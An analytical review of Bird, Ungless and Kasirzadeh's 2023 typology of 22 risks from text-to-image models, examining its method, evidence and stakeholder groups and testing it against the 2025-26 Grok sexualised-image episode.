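# Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh's typology of risks from text-to-image models

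## What the paper classifies and how the typology was made

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. The first ones to reach a wide public came out in 2022: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April, Midjourney in July and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in August. In *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) reviewed research on the dangers of these models and sorted them into 22 risks in three categories. Nine of the risks come under discrimination and exclusion, six under harmful misuse, and seven under misinformation and disinformation. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people spread without intending to deceive, while disinformation is content of this kind that they spread in order to deceive.

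Charlotte Bird and Eddie Ungless, doctoral researchers at the University of Edinburgh, contributed equally to the paper. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the third author, was at the Alan Turing Institute. They wrote it for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held in Montréal in August 2023. They use "typology" and "taxonomy" interchangeably for their classification.

### How a text-to-image model works

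Text-to-image models are trained on images paired with text descriptions. People can write captions by hand for small collections, but billions of images are too many. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (2023) that developers instead use programs to collect images from the web along with their alt text, the short description a web page attaches to an image. The largest collection they list, LAION-5B, holds about 5.85 billion pairs. Its automatic filters checked the file format and whether the text matched the image, but Katirai and colleagues list no filter for offensive content and no consent or licence. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues warn in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) that users often do not know how much stereotyping, toxic and pornographic material such datasets contain.

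The model also needs a way to connect words with pictures. Most models of the 2022 generation used CLIP for this, a network trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to match texts with images. CLIP converts each text or image into a list of numbers, so that a picture and its caption have similar lists.

Text-to-image models usually make pictures through a process called diffusion. During training, random noise is added to an image in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps, using the encoded caption as a guide. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. The network is trained to produce an image similar to the one that originally went with the text. Katirai and colleagues point out that developers who optimise for image quality alone tend to overlook fairness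 and cost.

Many of the risks in the typology follow from how these models are trained and released. The people who made the scraped images, and the people who appear in them, had no say in their use. When a prompt doesn't specify something, such as the sex or skin colour of "a developer", the model uses whatever was common in the data. Sometimes it reproduces a training image almost exactly. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own machine avoids the controls that a company can put on a server. Generated images that people post online can end up in the training data of the next model.

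Bird and colleagues considered models that take in text and produce a picture, but the technology has changed since 2023. Diffusion still dominates, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), but autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece much as a language model builds a sentence, have developed alongside it. Newer designs draw on both to interpret and generate images within one model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an autoregressive generator, built into a chat model, that can work from text and transform pictures users supply. OpenAI links the change of design to new capabilities and new risks. Users of commercial products also now rarely use a model on its own. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI runs safety checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

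### The model for the typology

By 2023 researchers had discussed the risks of language models at length, but those of image generators much less. The best-known classification of language-model risks, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), came from a large group, mostly at DeepMind. It described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like chatbots, and a sixth covering automation, unequal access and the environment. A shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), became a standard reference. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many published lists of AI risks, used it as its starting framework, partly because it and its companion papers were among the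 most cited in the field.

Kasirzadeh co-authored both versions. Both exclude models that combine language with vision, and the 2021 report added that such models "require distinct risk assessments". The 2023 typology provides one for text-to-image models.

The typology follows earlier work by Weidinger and colleagues in covering only what Bird and colleagues call immediate risks. The earlier work left out dangers that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, and the typology likewise keeps to the models of its day.

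Bird and colleagues also take the labels "anticipated" and "observed" from Weidinger and colleagues, but they change what the labels mean. For Weidinger and colleagues, an observed risk is one that researchers have already evidenced in language models, while an anticipated risk has not yet appeared but seems likely enough to deserve attention. Each risk is one or the other. Bird and colleagues call a risk anticipated when researchers have predicted it and observed when someone has investigated it empirically, so a study that looked for a harm and found little of it would still be cited under "observed". The labels also no longer exclude each other. The summary table has a column of citations for each, and a risk can have entries in both columns, in one, or in neither. Readers who know the earlier taxonomy could easily misread "observed" as meaning that the harm has happened.

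Bird and colleagues also broadened the scope to cover the development of models as well as their use. Weidinger and colleagues had covered the operation of language models and mostly left out training, including the working conditions of the people who label data. The typology can therefore include the people whose images went into the training set and the moderators who screen a model's output before release. This seems the better choice for image generators, since so many of the disputes are about the training data.

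### Search and sorting

Bird and colleagues describe their method in a two-paragraph appendix. They began with eight seed papers. Five deal with bias: a study of whether ethical instructions in a prompt change the output, two studies of social bias in text-to-image models, an audit of a web-scraped dataset for misogyny and pornography, and a study of demographic bias in artificially generated faces. They chose the other three, two surveys of deepfakes and one of diffusion models, to bring in work on misinformation. Deepfakes are synthetic images, video or audio that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

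The choice of seeds skews the search. Five seeds cover bias, but none was chosen for harmful misuse, which is one of the typology's categories, though the dataset audit overlaps with it. No seed is about copyright, privacy or employment. The two deepfake surveys date from 2019 and 2020, before text-to-image models were in wide use, so the search for misinformation started from literature on an older technology. A search from these seeds would probably find well-documented bias in model outputs and many predictions about disinformation carried over from face-swapped video.

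Starting from the seeds, Bird and colleagues used the API of Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million academic papers, to find over 300 papers. They kept the 43 that discussed text-to-image technology in a "substantial and useful" way and found 40 more, most of them technical, through extensive manual searches. They then read the collected papers to identify stakeholders, risks, empirical investigations and open questions.

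Nobody could repeat the search from this description. Bird and colleagues do not say how they got from eight seed papers to 300, whether by following citations, using the index's recommendations or searching for terms taken from the seeds. They give no date for the search and do not define "substantial and useful". They also do not say who screened the papers, whether a second person checked the screening, or why the hand search stopped. The reference list has 180 entries, including news stories and think-tank reports, and does not mark the 83 papers they reviewed. Loose methods were common in so young a field. Katirai and colleagues also relied on hand searches and on following references from core papers, but they called their review non-exhaustive and said they stopped when they judged that they had reached saturation.

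Bird and colleagues combined deduction and induction. They assumed the three categories from the start and drew the individual risks out of the papers. The fixed categories limited where some risks could go. Weidinger and colleagues had an area for economic harms, but the typology has none, so artists' loss of work sits under discrimination and exclusion, as does the psychological strain on moderators. Unequal accuracy in tools that detect fakes is a form of bias, yet it appears under misinformation and disinformation. Bird and colleagues grant that the categories overlap and defend them as an aid to clear thinking and to mitigation. Katirai and colleagues instead let their groups emerge from the literature and ended with seven (data issues, intellectual property, bias, privacy, and effects on the informational, cultural and natural environments). Most of these have a counterpart among the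 22 risks, so the assumed categories probably affect where a reader finds a risk more than whether the typology includes it.

Finally, Bird and colleagues looked for gaps. They considered harms documented for other technologies and stakeholders overlooked in the literature on image generators, and added risks accordingly. Some rows of the table therefore have a dash in both evidence columns. Bird and colleagues inferred these risks by analogy and gave them the same standing in the table as risks supported by several studies.

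This step partly makes up for a weakness of literature reviews, which can only collect what someone has already written down. In *Beyond the ML Model*, a paper from the same conference, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) instead applied two safety engineering methods, FMEA and STPA, to a text-to-image case study at three stages: data processing, integration of the model with other models, and use. Analysts using these methods start from the system and work out how it could fail, so they can identify hazards that no paper has mentioned. The methods are less useful than a review for showing how much evidence exists for each hazard.

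### What the table records for each risk

Each of the 22 risks has four labels: its category, the stakeholders involved, the type of harm and the evidence. Copyright infringement, for example, is in the harmful misuse category. Its stakeholders are users, data sources and regulators, and its harm is financial loss. The evidence for it is three citations under "observed" and none under "anticipated".

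The top level of the typology is the category of risk. Stakeholder groups are an attribute of each risk, and most risks involve two or more of them, although the abstract's phrase "a taxonomy of risks across six key stakeholder groups" could suggest that the groups are the main divisions.

Bird and colleagues classify types of harm using a distinction common in research on algorithmic bias. Representational harm comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way or leaving it out, as when a model shows every family as Western and heterosexual. Allocative harm comes from giving some groups less of a resource, opportunity or service. A model that works well only for people who write standard American English does both kinds of harm. The table adds plainer labels such as financial loss, emotional harm, privacy loss and loss of trust, which the paper does not define. "Incite violence"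 is also listed as a harm, although it describes something an image might cause people to do.

The table lists stakeholders and harms side by side without matching them. For sexual images, the stakeholders are data subjects, users and affected parties, and the harms are representational, emotional and financial, but a reader has to work out from the text which harm falls on whom. The table also doesn't rate likelihood or severity, which limits its practical use. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) similarly argues that taxonomies of language-model harms are invaluable for mapping the field but too broad for assessing a particular application.

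### The six stakeholder groups

Bird and colleagues took four of their groups from *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), a paper on who needs explanations of automated decisions. Langer and colleagues distinguished users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Bird and colleagues left out deployers, the people who decide where a system goes into use, and gave no reason. The omission matters for image generators because a company that builds someone else's model into its own app is neither the model's developer nor an ordinary user. Bird and colleagues also added two groups: data sources, who made the images used in training, and data subjects, who appear in them.

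Bird and colleagues make an argument about power for most of the groups. They argue that developers have the most. Training a leading model takes so much computing capacity and storage that a few companies and well-funded institutions, mainly in the Global North and China, do most of the development. Their teams lack diversity, so images that reflect only a dominant culture can go unnoticed.

Data sources have little power by comparison. Developers usually take their work without permission or credit, and a model may then produce near copies of it. Data subjects are in an even weaker position, because public debate over training data has been about copyright, which protects whoever made an image, not the person in it. Bird and colleagues single out sex workers, whose images are common in the datasets but whose consent hardly anyone discusses.

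Users benefit unequally from the technology, because commercial services exclude some territories and good results depend on fluency in the language of the training data. Users also include people who do harm with the models, from state propagandists to hobbyists who make pornography of real people. The stakeholders listed in the table can therefore be people who are harmed, people who cause harm, or both.

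Affected parties are people influenced by a model's output, whether or not they use the model. Bird and colleagues include creative workers, who may feel forced to adopt the tools to keep earning a living, though the table row on their loss of work lists data sources and users instead. They also include marginalised communities, whom the models stereotype and whose distorted depictions may end up in later training sets. Women, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people have less power to contest a falsehood once it spreads, and communities with poor access to detection software are more exposed to it. Of the six groups, regulators get the thinnest discussion. Bird and colleagues review legal instruments, most of them European, and consider how to adapt them, but say little about what power regulators have over the developers.

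### Limits of scope

Bird and colleagues describe the typology's limits in two ways. The introduction confines it to "immediate" risks, which reads as a limit in time, given that the typology draws on the work of Weidinger and colleagues. Near the end, they write that they focused on harms that come directly from developing and using the models, and left out indirect ones for lack of space. This second limit concerns causation rather than time, so it excludes different risks. For example, a model's electricity use is immediate, but it is missing from the 22 risks because Bird and colleagues count environmental damage as indirect.

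The line Bird and colleagues draw between the risks they include and environmental harm, which they leave out, is hard to defend. Political instability is among their 22 risks, yet it needs a longer chain of causes than a data centre's emissions, since people have to see an image, believe it and act on it. Weidinger and colleagues included environmental harm in their taxonomy, and Katirai and colleagues made the natural environment one of their seven groups. Bird and colleagues left it out because of the page limit, and they call for research on it.

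## The 22 risks and the evidence for each

The table below lists the 22 risks and the stakeholders that Bird and colleagues assign to each. The last two columns show how many works they cite for each risk as anticipated (predicted by researchers) and as observed (investigated empirically).

| Risk | Stakeholders | Anticipated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discrimination and exclusion* | | | |
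| Cultural and racial bias | Users, affected parties | 2 | 3 |
| Gender and sexuality bias | Users, affected parties | 3 | 3 |
| Class bias | Users, affected parties | 0 | 1 |
| Disability bias | Users, affected parties | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of work for creatives | Data sources, users | 3 | 1 |
| Religious bias and ageism | Users, affected parties | 0 | 0 |
| Dialect bias | Users | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-release moderation | Developers, affected parties | 0 | 0 |
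| Job replacement | Affected parties, regulators | 1 | 2 |
| *Harmful misuse* | | | |
| Sexual images | Data subjects, users, affected parties | 2 | 1 |
| Sexualised images of children | Data subjects, users, affected parties, regulators | 0 | 1 |
| Violent or taboo content | Developers, users, affected parties | 4 | 0 |
| Privacy infringement | Data sources, data subjects, regulators | 0 | 1 |
| Copyright infringement | Users, data sources, regulators | 0 | 3 |
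| Cybersecurity threats | Data sources, data subjects, regulators | 0 | 0 |
| *Misinformation and disinformation* | | | |
| Likeness reproduction | Data subjects, users, affected parties | 5 | 1 |
| Misleading harmful content | Users, affected parties | 9 | 2 |
| Fraud and scams | Users, affected parties | 5 | 0 |
| Detection and classification bias | Developers, data subjects, users, affected parties | 0 | 5 |
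| Polarisation | Users, affected parties | 5 | 1 |
| Miscommunication | Developers, users, affected parties | 3 | 0 |
| Socio-political instability | Users, affected parties, regulators | 7 | 1 |

Nine of the 22 risks have citations for both observed and anticipated harms, six for observed harms only and three for anticipated harms only. Four have no citations of either kind: religious bias and ageism (counted as one risk), dialect bias, pre-release moderation and cybersecurity threats.

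The misinformation and disinformation category has 34 of the 49 citations for predictions, and the other two categories share the remaining 15. Fifteen risks have some observed evidence, but for nine of them it comes from a single work. A few papers are cited repeatedly, so a weakness in one can affect the evidence for several risks.

### Discrimination and exclusion

Bird and colleagues define socially biased output as output that "reflects and perpetuates stereotypes and social hierarchies". An ordinary request for a picture of a nurse can produce an image that repeats a stereotype, even if nobody intends it. Bird and colleagues warn that bias research has concentrated on a few demographic groups and may therefore underestimate the problem.

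Four of the rows cite *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), in which Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate photos of the faces of people with various traits and occupations, with 100 images per prompt. For ten occupations, they compared the results with US labour statistics. To classify the faces, they used CLIP to compute an average representation of each gender and racial group from photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, then assigned each generated face to the nearest average. By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56% of real ones in the United States. All the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were female.

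Rewording the prompt often failed to remove the bias. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin. DALL-E, which had some protection against bias, did better on occupations and showed a range of skin tones. But it still drew a run-down house next to an African man and a better one next to an American.

The percentages are approximate because CLIP has its own biases. Bianchi and colleagues also say they chose striking examples because examples move people to act more than base rates do. Their study is good evidence that ordinary prompts can produce strong stereotypes, but weaker evidence of how often this happens across all prompts.

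The paper is even weaker evidence for class and disability, where it is the only citation. Its images of poverty mostly link poverty with Africa or dark skin, so class bias is hard to separate from racial bias. Its main text supports the disability claim with one DALL-E prompt, "a disabled woman leading a meeting", which produced a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when "blonde" replaced "disabled".

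Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-Eval*, ran a more systematic test. They combined 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", added three prompts without a profession, and generated nine images for each of the 252 prompts with each of three models: minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion. Automatic classifiers judged the gender and skin tone of the people in the images. Karlo and Stable Diffusion made every engineer male and every library assistant female. Cho and colleagues scored each model by its distance from an even split, where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 0.5 means only one gender. Stable Diffusion scored 0.36, equivalent to an average split of about 86 to 14 in one direction or the other.

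Skin tone hardly varied with profession. Skin tones in all three models' images stayed around 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, so very light and very dark skin were rare whatever the job. These results come from the revised 2023 version of Cho and colleagues' paper. Bird and colleagues cite the study as evidence of gender and racial bias tied to occupations or objects in DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. The revised version supports this for gender but not for skin tone. Cho and colleagues could not test the original DALL-E because OpenAI had not released it.

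The two studies may both be right about race and occupation in Stable Diffusion, despite their apparent disagreement, because they measured different things. Bianchi and colleagues compared whole faces with the faces of each racial group, while Cho and colleagues corrected for lighting and measured skin colour alone. A model could give software developers European features without making their skin much lighter than that of other people it draws.

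Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, studied images of people who are not cisgender, a group that earlier studies had barely covered. Ungless later co-authored the typology. The team put identity terms into ten prompt templates and generated images with DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Six annotators labelled 984 images and found nudity in 12% of those of trans people and 14% of those of two-spirit people (two-spirit is an Indigenous American identity). Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for prompts such as "a woman", which don't specify whether the person is trans.

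Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 35 non-cisgender people who knew something about AI, and interviewed four of them. Most respondents expected harm, of moderate severity on average. They disliked simple fixes, because they thought ignoring identity terms would erase them and adding warnings would associate them with offensive material. They preferred better training data, though some worried about the safety of compiling labelled pictures of a marginalised group. Thirty of the 35 were white, and nearly all lived in North America, Europe or Australia.

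The two rows about jobs fit this category less well. Bird and colleagues discuss job loss at the end of their section on bias without explaining why it belongs there. They come closest to giving a reason earlier in the paper, where they expect the pressure on creative workers to adopt the tools to have "exclusionary effects" on communities that are unfamiliar with the technology or struggle to compete in a crowded market. On this view, job loss is unfair because some people have less chance to adapt. But an illustrator who knows the tools well can also lose work to them, and "discrimination" describes that loss poorly.

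The evidence on jobs is also labelled inconsistently. The table cites Eloundou and colleagues (2023) as observed evidence that creatives lose work, but as anticipated evidence of job replacement. "Anticipated" is the better label in both rows, because Eloundou and colleagues estimated how exposed different occupations are to language models. They did not study image generators or count lost jobs.

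More recent work shows that text-to-image models still produce stereotypes. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested five open models with prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, and human raters found harmful stereotypes in 43.6% of the images they checked. The figure measures what the models will draw on request, so it cannot be compared with the figures from 2022 and does not show whether a plain request for a nurse still produces only women.

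### Harmful misuse

Bird and colleagues include both deliberate and accidental misuse in this category. Their example of accidental misuse is the prompt "a hijabi having a drink", which might produce a picture of a Muslim woman drinking alcohol. The prompt does not specify the drink, and the model cannot detect that the image would offend.

The main study of sexualised images of children is an example of this. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, gave Stable Diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP prompts that stated only an age between 12 and 18 and whether the person was a girl or a boy. They generated 100 images for each prompt and ran an automatic classifier on them. For girls, the classifier labelled up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's images and up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's as sexualised. For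 boys, it never labelled more than 9%. The label covers everything from suggestive to explicit images. Two researchers also checked a sample of VQGAN-CLIP's images by hand, and each judged more of them to be sexualised than the classifier had.

Bird and colleagues report different figures for this study, more than 30% for girls and no more than 11% for boys, perhaps because they used an earlier version, but the rate is higher for girls in both sets of figures. Wolfe and colleagues also found a likely cause in CLIP, which both image generators use. In eight of the nine versions they tested, CLIP associated pictures of businesswomen with sexual descriptions more strongly than it did pictures of businessmen.

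Since the prompts asked for nothing sexual, these results are evidence of bias at least as much as of misuse. A BBC investigation had already found people trading AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery online, which is better evidence of misuse. Bird and colleagues mention the investigation in their text but not in their table, where the only evidence in this row is the study by Wolfe and colleagues.

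The text and the table disagree elsewhere too. In the text, Bird and colleagues credit Ungless and colleagues with evidence on sexual images and on offensive images from neutral prompts, but neither of the corresponding rows in the table cites them. The table therefore lists no observed evidence for violent or taboo content, although by the paper's own account it should. One of the four works cited as predictions in that row is an experiment, in which Struppek and colleagues showed that a model with a tampered component can produce unwanted images.

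The rows on privacy and copyright depend on experiments that tested whether models copy their training images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) counted an image as copied if it contained an object that appears identically in a training image, ignoring small changes such as a flip. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 pictures of faces reproduced whole pictures. With the full set of about 30,000, the closest matches were very similar but not identical. They detected no copying in a model trained on the large ImageNet dataset.

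More training data does not always prevent copying. Somepalli and colleagues found clear copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on over two billion images. They compared that output with only 12 million of the training images, so they probably missed many other copies.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter test that required the whole image to be a near copy. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Each generated image starts from different random noise, so if many come out almost identical, the model has probably memorised a picture. The team confirmed 109 near copies, of which 58% were photographs of a recognisable person and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use. Imagen,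 a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its own training data.

Bird and colleagues write that text-to-image models "often replicate content". For Stable Diffusion, the stricter test suggests that whole-image copying is rare. The model reproduced 109 of 350,000 images, or about 0.03%, and those 350,000 were the ones it was most likely to have memorised. The 35% figure that Bird and colleagues repeat is a share of the 109, or about 38 pictures.

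Nasr and colleagues also wrote that no one yet appeared to be "immediately harmed" by the leaks they demonstrated, since the pictures were already public. They worried about later models trained on sensitive data, such as medical images. Privacy infringement still counts as observed because that label requires only that someone has investigated the risk.

Somepalli and colleagues also excluded the imitation of style, one of artists' main complaints, from their copying experiments because it is subjective and usually does not infringe copyright. Bird and colleagues borrow the term "digital forgery" from them but apply it more widely, including to users who train a model on a particular artist's work. The experiments provide no evidence about that practice.

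Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and found that systems still produced copies even when duplicates had been removed from their training data. But *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on extra information or procedures, such as known captions or access to the training set. Ordinary users seldom have these, so it is unclear how often they get a copy by accident.

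Cybersecurity threats have no citations in the table. Bird and colleagues are thinking of convincing images in phishing emails, and of attackers who make tiny changes to a model's input to get harmful output.

Many models built for misuse have appeared since 2023. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites and found 23,947 text-to-image models whose descriptions advertised services that such sites prohibit or restrict. About 76% offered sexual content. The total includes 1,105 models for sexual content involving minors, 935 for the likenesses of real people and 9,065 for intellectual property infringement, and a model can belong to several of these groups. The number of distinct models is smaller than the total because Wang and colleagues counted each version, and each copy on another site, separately.

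These numbers show a gap in the typology's list of stakeholders. Bird and colleagues knew that users often retrain models to make explicit images, but they mostly treat misuse as something a user does with a developer's general-purpose model. Neither of their rows on sexual images lists developers as stakeholders. Someone who adapts a model for sexual content and publishes it is both a user and a developer, and other people can then make such images without any training of their own.

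### Misinformation and disinformation

Bird and colleagues arrange this category by scale. Individuals suffer when someone uses their likeness in a smear campaign, steals their identity for a scam or spreads degrading images of them. Society suffers when false images circulate in closed groups, where fact-checkers and people with other views cannot correct them, and attitudes harden. For whole communities, Bird and colleagues warn of election interference, disrupted markets and violence.

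Two other risks can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Miscommunication happens when a gesture, label or road sign in an image means something different in another culture. Detection bias arises when people or software are worse at recognising fakes of some groups, which leaves those groups less protected.

Polarisation and political instability should both count as anticipated risks only, because the evidence cited as observed does not show a political effect. For both risks, that evidence is a single study of how people detect deepfakes, by Lovato and colleagues (2022). Bird and colleagues cite it for homophily, which here means that similarity between the viewer and the person shown affects detection. Polarisation may well become more likely if people cannot recognise fakes, but a study of recognition does not measure whether anyone's politics changed.

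With the change for creatives' loss of work and the one for the missing evidence on violent or taboo content, seven risks would have both kinds of citation instead of nine, and five would have only predictions instead of three.

Other observed citations in this category are also indirect. Detection and classification bias has five, the most in the table, but one is the paper that introduced CLIP, which doesn't study fakes. Bird and colleagues say only that unequal accuracy in classification "could influence" the detection of misinformation. The one observed citation for likeness reproduction is Somepalli and colleagues, who looked for copied training images, not for people using a likeness to deceive. Fraud and scams has five predictions and no empirical study.

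The counts by Wang and colleagues suggest that early researchers may have overestimated political uses compared with sexual ones. Only 20 of the 23,947 models advertised political misinformation. The typology has seven citations for predictions of socio-political instability and two for predictions of sexual images.

The comparison is limited because someone who wants a fake picture of a politician can often use a general model. Wang and colleagues searched public descriptions for keywords, so they would miss models whose makers didn't state their purpose, and propagandists have good reason not to. Their figures measure the supply of specialised models, but a single widely shared image could matter more than thousands of models that few people use. Neither these counts nor the study by Lovato and colleagues can show whether generated images have changed how anyone voted.

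## Sorting a real case with the typology and with later frameworks

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, and it would post the result publicly. The episode is a good test of the typology because journalists and regulators documented it closely, and because it happened more than two years after Bird and colleagues settled on their categories.

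### What Grok's users made

The best figures come from the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

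The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65% of them as sexualised, which scales up to just over three million images. This estimate is higher partly because the centre included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the centre scaled up to more than 23,000. Because the count is small, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

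AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis, examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. That comes to about 43% of all images, close to the Times figure, although the definitions differ.

All three counts describe what the images show, so they don't measure how many people had agreed to appear that way. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the centre cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or prompts, or determined whether people had consented. Musk's bikini picture of himself would count as sexualised under the centre's definition. The number of non-consensual images is therefore unknown, though the Times found that many requests were to remove the clothes of women and children.

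Regulators have since confirmed the main facts. Karadeglija's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner found that people used Grok to make millions of sexualised deepfakes and that the image tool launched without adequate safeguards. When the European Commission opened its own investigation, it wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised".

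### Choosing the rows

At least four of the typology's 22 risks apply: sexual images, sexualised images of children, likeness reproduction and privacy infringement. The categories may overlap, but anyone counting cases by risk would have to count this one four times or choose one risk, and the paper gives no rule for choosing.

Likeness reproduction fits by name, since the images showed real people. But Bird and colleagues put it under misinformation and disinformation, and the Grok images did harm without deceiving anyone. Grok's own account posted them, often in answer to a public request, so most viewers would have known they were fake. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself replied, "I didn't give you my permission". She was complaining about consent, which no row specifically covers. The likeness reproduction row would fit better if someone later passed the same picture off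 as a real photograph.

The privacy row has the opposite problem, because its category suits the case but its content does not. Bird and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that reproduce private pictures from their training data. The Canadian commissioner objected instead that people who had posted pictures for an unrelated purpose could not have expected this use of them, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). The row also leaves users out of its stakeholders, although in this case users chose whose picture to alter.

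The case may also fit a fifth row, violent or taboo content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that some of the altered pictures showed children being physically harmed. Of the five rows, only this one lists developers as stakeholders. In discussing it, Bird and colleagues say that developers bear a burden to anticipate and prevent deliberate misuse. The same reasoning applies to sexual images, so that row should list developers too.

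It is less clear that the case involves gender bias. Most of the people in the images were women, but that could reflect what users asked for. To show bias in the model, someone would have to give Grok matching requests about men and women and compare how often it complied.

The evidence labels also don't show how much has changed. The typology's table already lists sexual images as "observed" because of one study, and under Bird and colleagues' definition the label would stay the same after Grok. A reader cannot use it to tell a laboratory result from millions of images on a public network.

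### Who caused the harm and who suffered it

The table below sets out the parties in the Grok case and the typology's closest stakeholder group for each.

| Party | Part in the case | Group in the typology |
|---|---|---|
| People who requested the images | Caused the harm | Users |
| People in the photographs | Suffered the harm | Affected parties; data subjects only if they also appear in the training data |
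| People who saw the images on X | May have seen sexual content against their wishes | Affected parties or users |
| xAI | Developed Grok | Developers |
| X | Ran the platform where Grok posted the images | None |
| Privacy and online safety authorities | Investigated the companies | Regulators |

The typology's table has no equivalent of the middle column. The paper's text is clearer in places but inconsistent. Bird and colleagues call users the primary creators of non-consensual pornography, but also describe them as people who might come across pornography by accident. They describe affected parties as consumers of harmful content "and often victims" of it. They list regulators as stakeholders when discussing non-consensual sexual images, but not in the table's row for sexual images.

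The people in the photographs are the hardest to classify. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that Grok's new feature let users alter pictures already on the platform. A woman whose photo someone altered may not have been in the training data, in which case she is not a data subject. A model that works only from a written prompt can usually draw a good likeness of a person only if its training data included pictures of her or someone retrained it on them. Image editing removed that requirement, so anyone with a photo online became a possible target.

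Bird and colleagues partly foresaw the difficulty. Their discussion of deepfake pornography describes damage to the identity and bodily agency of the "image subject", but their table does not include this group. The simplest fix is to define data subjects as anyone depicted in the training data, a picture supplied by a user, or the output.

The typology has no group for the platform, because it omits deployers. xAI owned X at the time, but regulators treated the two separately. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened one complaint against X Corp. as the platform's operator and another against xAI as Grok's developer. The European Commission is investigating how X assessed the risks of building Grok into its service. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk.

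The omission matters because the platform could act quickly. On 8 January, X restricted image generation to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said it would stop Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private, so the change did more to limit public circulation than to end the misuse.

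### The same case in four later frameworks

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing AI systems at three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test the system and its parts in isolation. For Grok, they would check whether it can convincingly undress a person in a photograph and whether its filters prevent this. At the human interaction layer, they study how people use the system, including how easily a malicious user gets what they want. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, such as whether women stop posting pictures of themselves.

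Unlike the typology, this framework can explain why the number of images fell after X restricted who could use the image generator on 8 January, even if the model could still do everything it had done the day before. A capability test would not have detected that change, or the effect of a public account that posts its output where the victim and her acquaintances can see it.

The layers are less useful for identifying the harm. The Grok case belongs to all three, and nothing in the layers separates an image of a child from one of an adult. The woman in the picture is also hard to place at the human interaction layer, because Weidinger and colleagues centre it on people who use a system or see its output, and she may be harmed without doing either. An evaluator would need a list of harms like the typology's to decide what to test at each layer.

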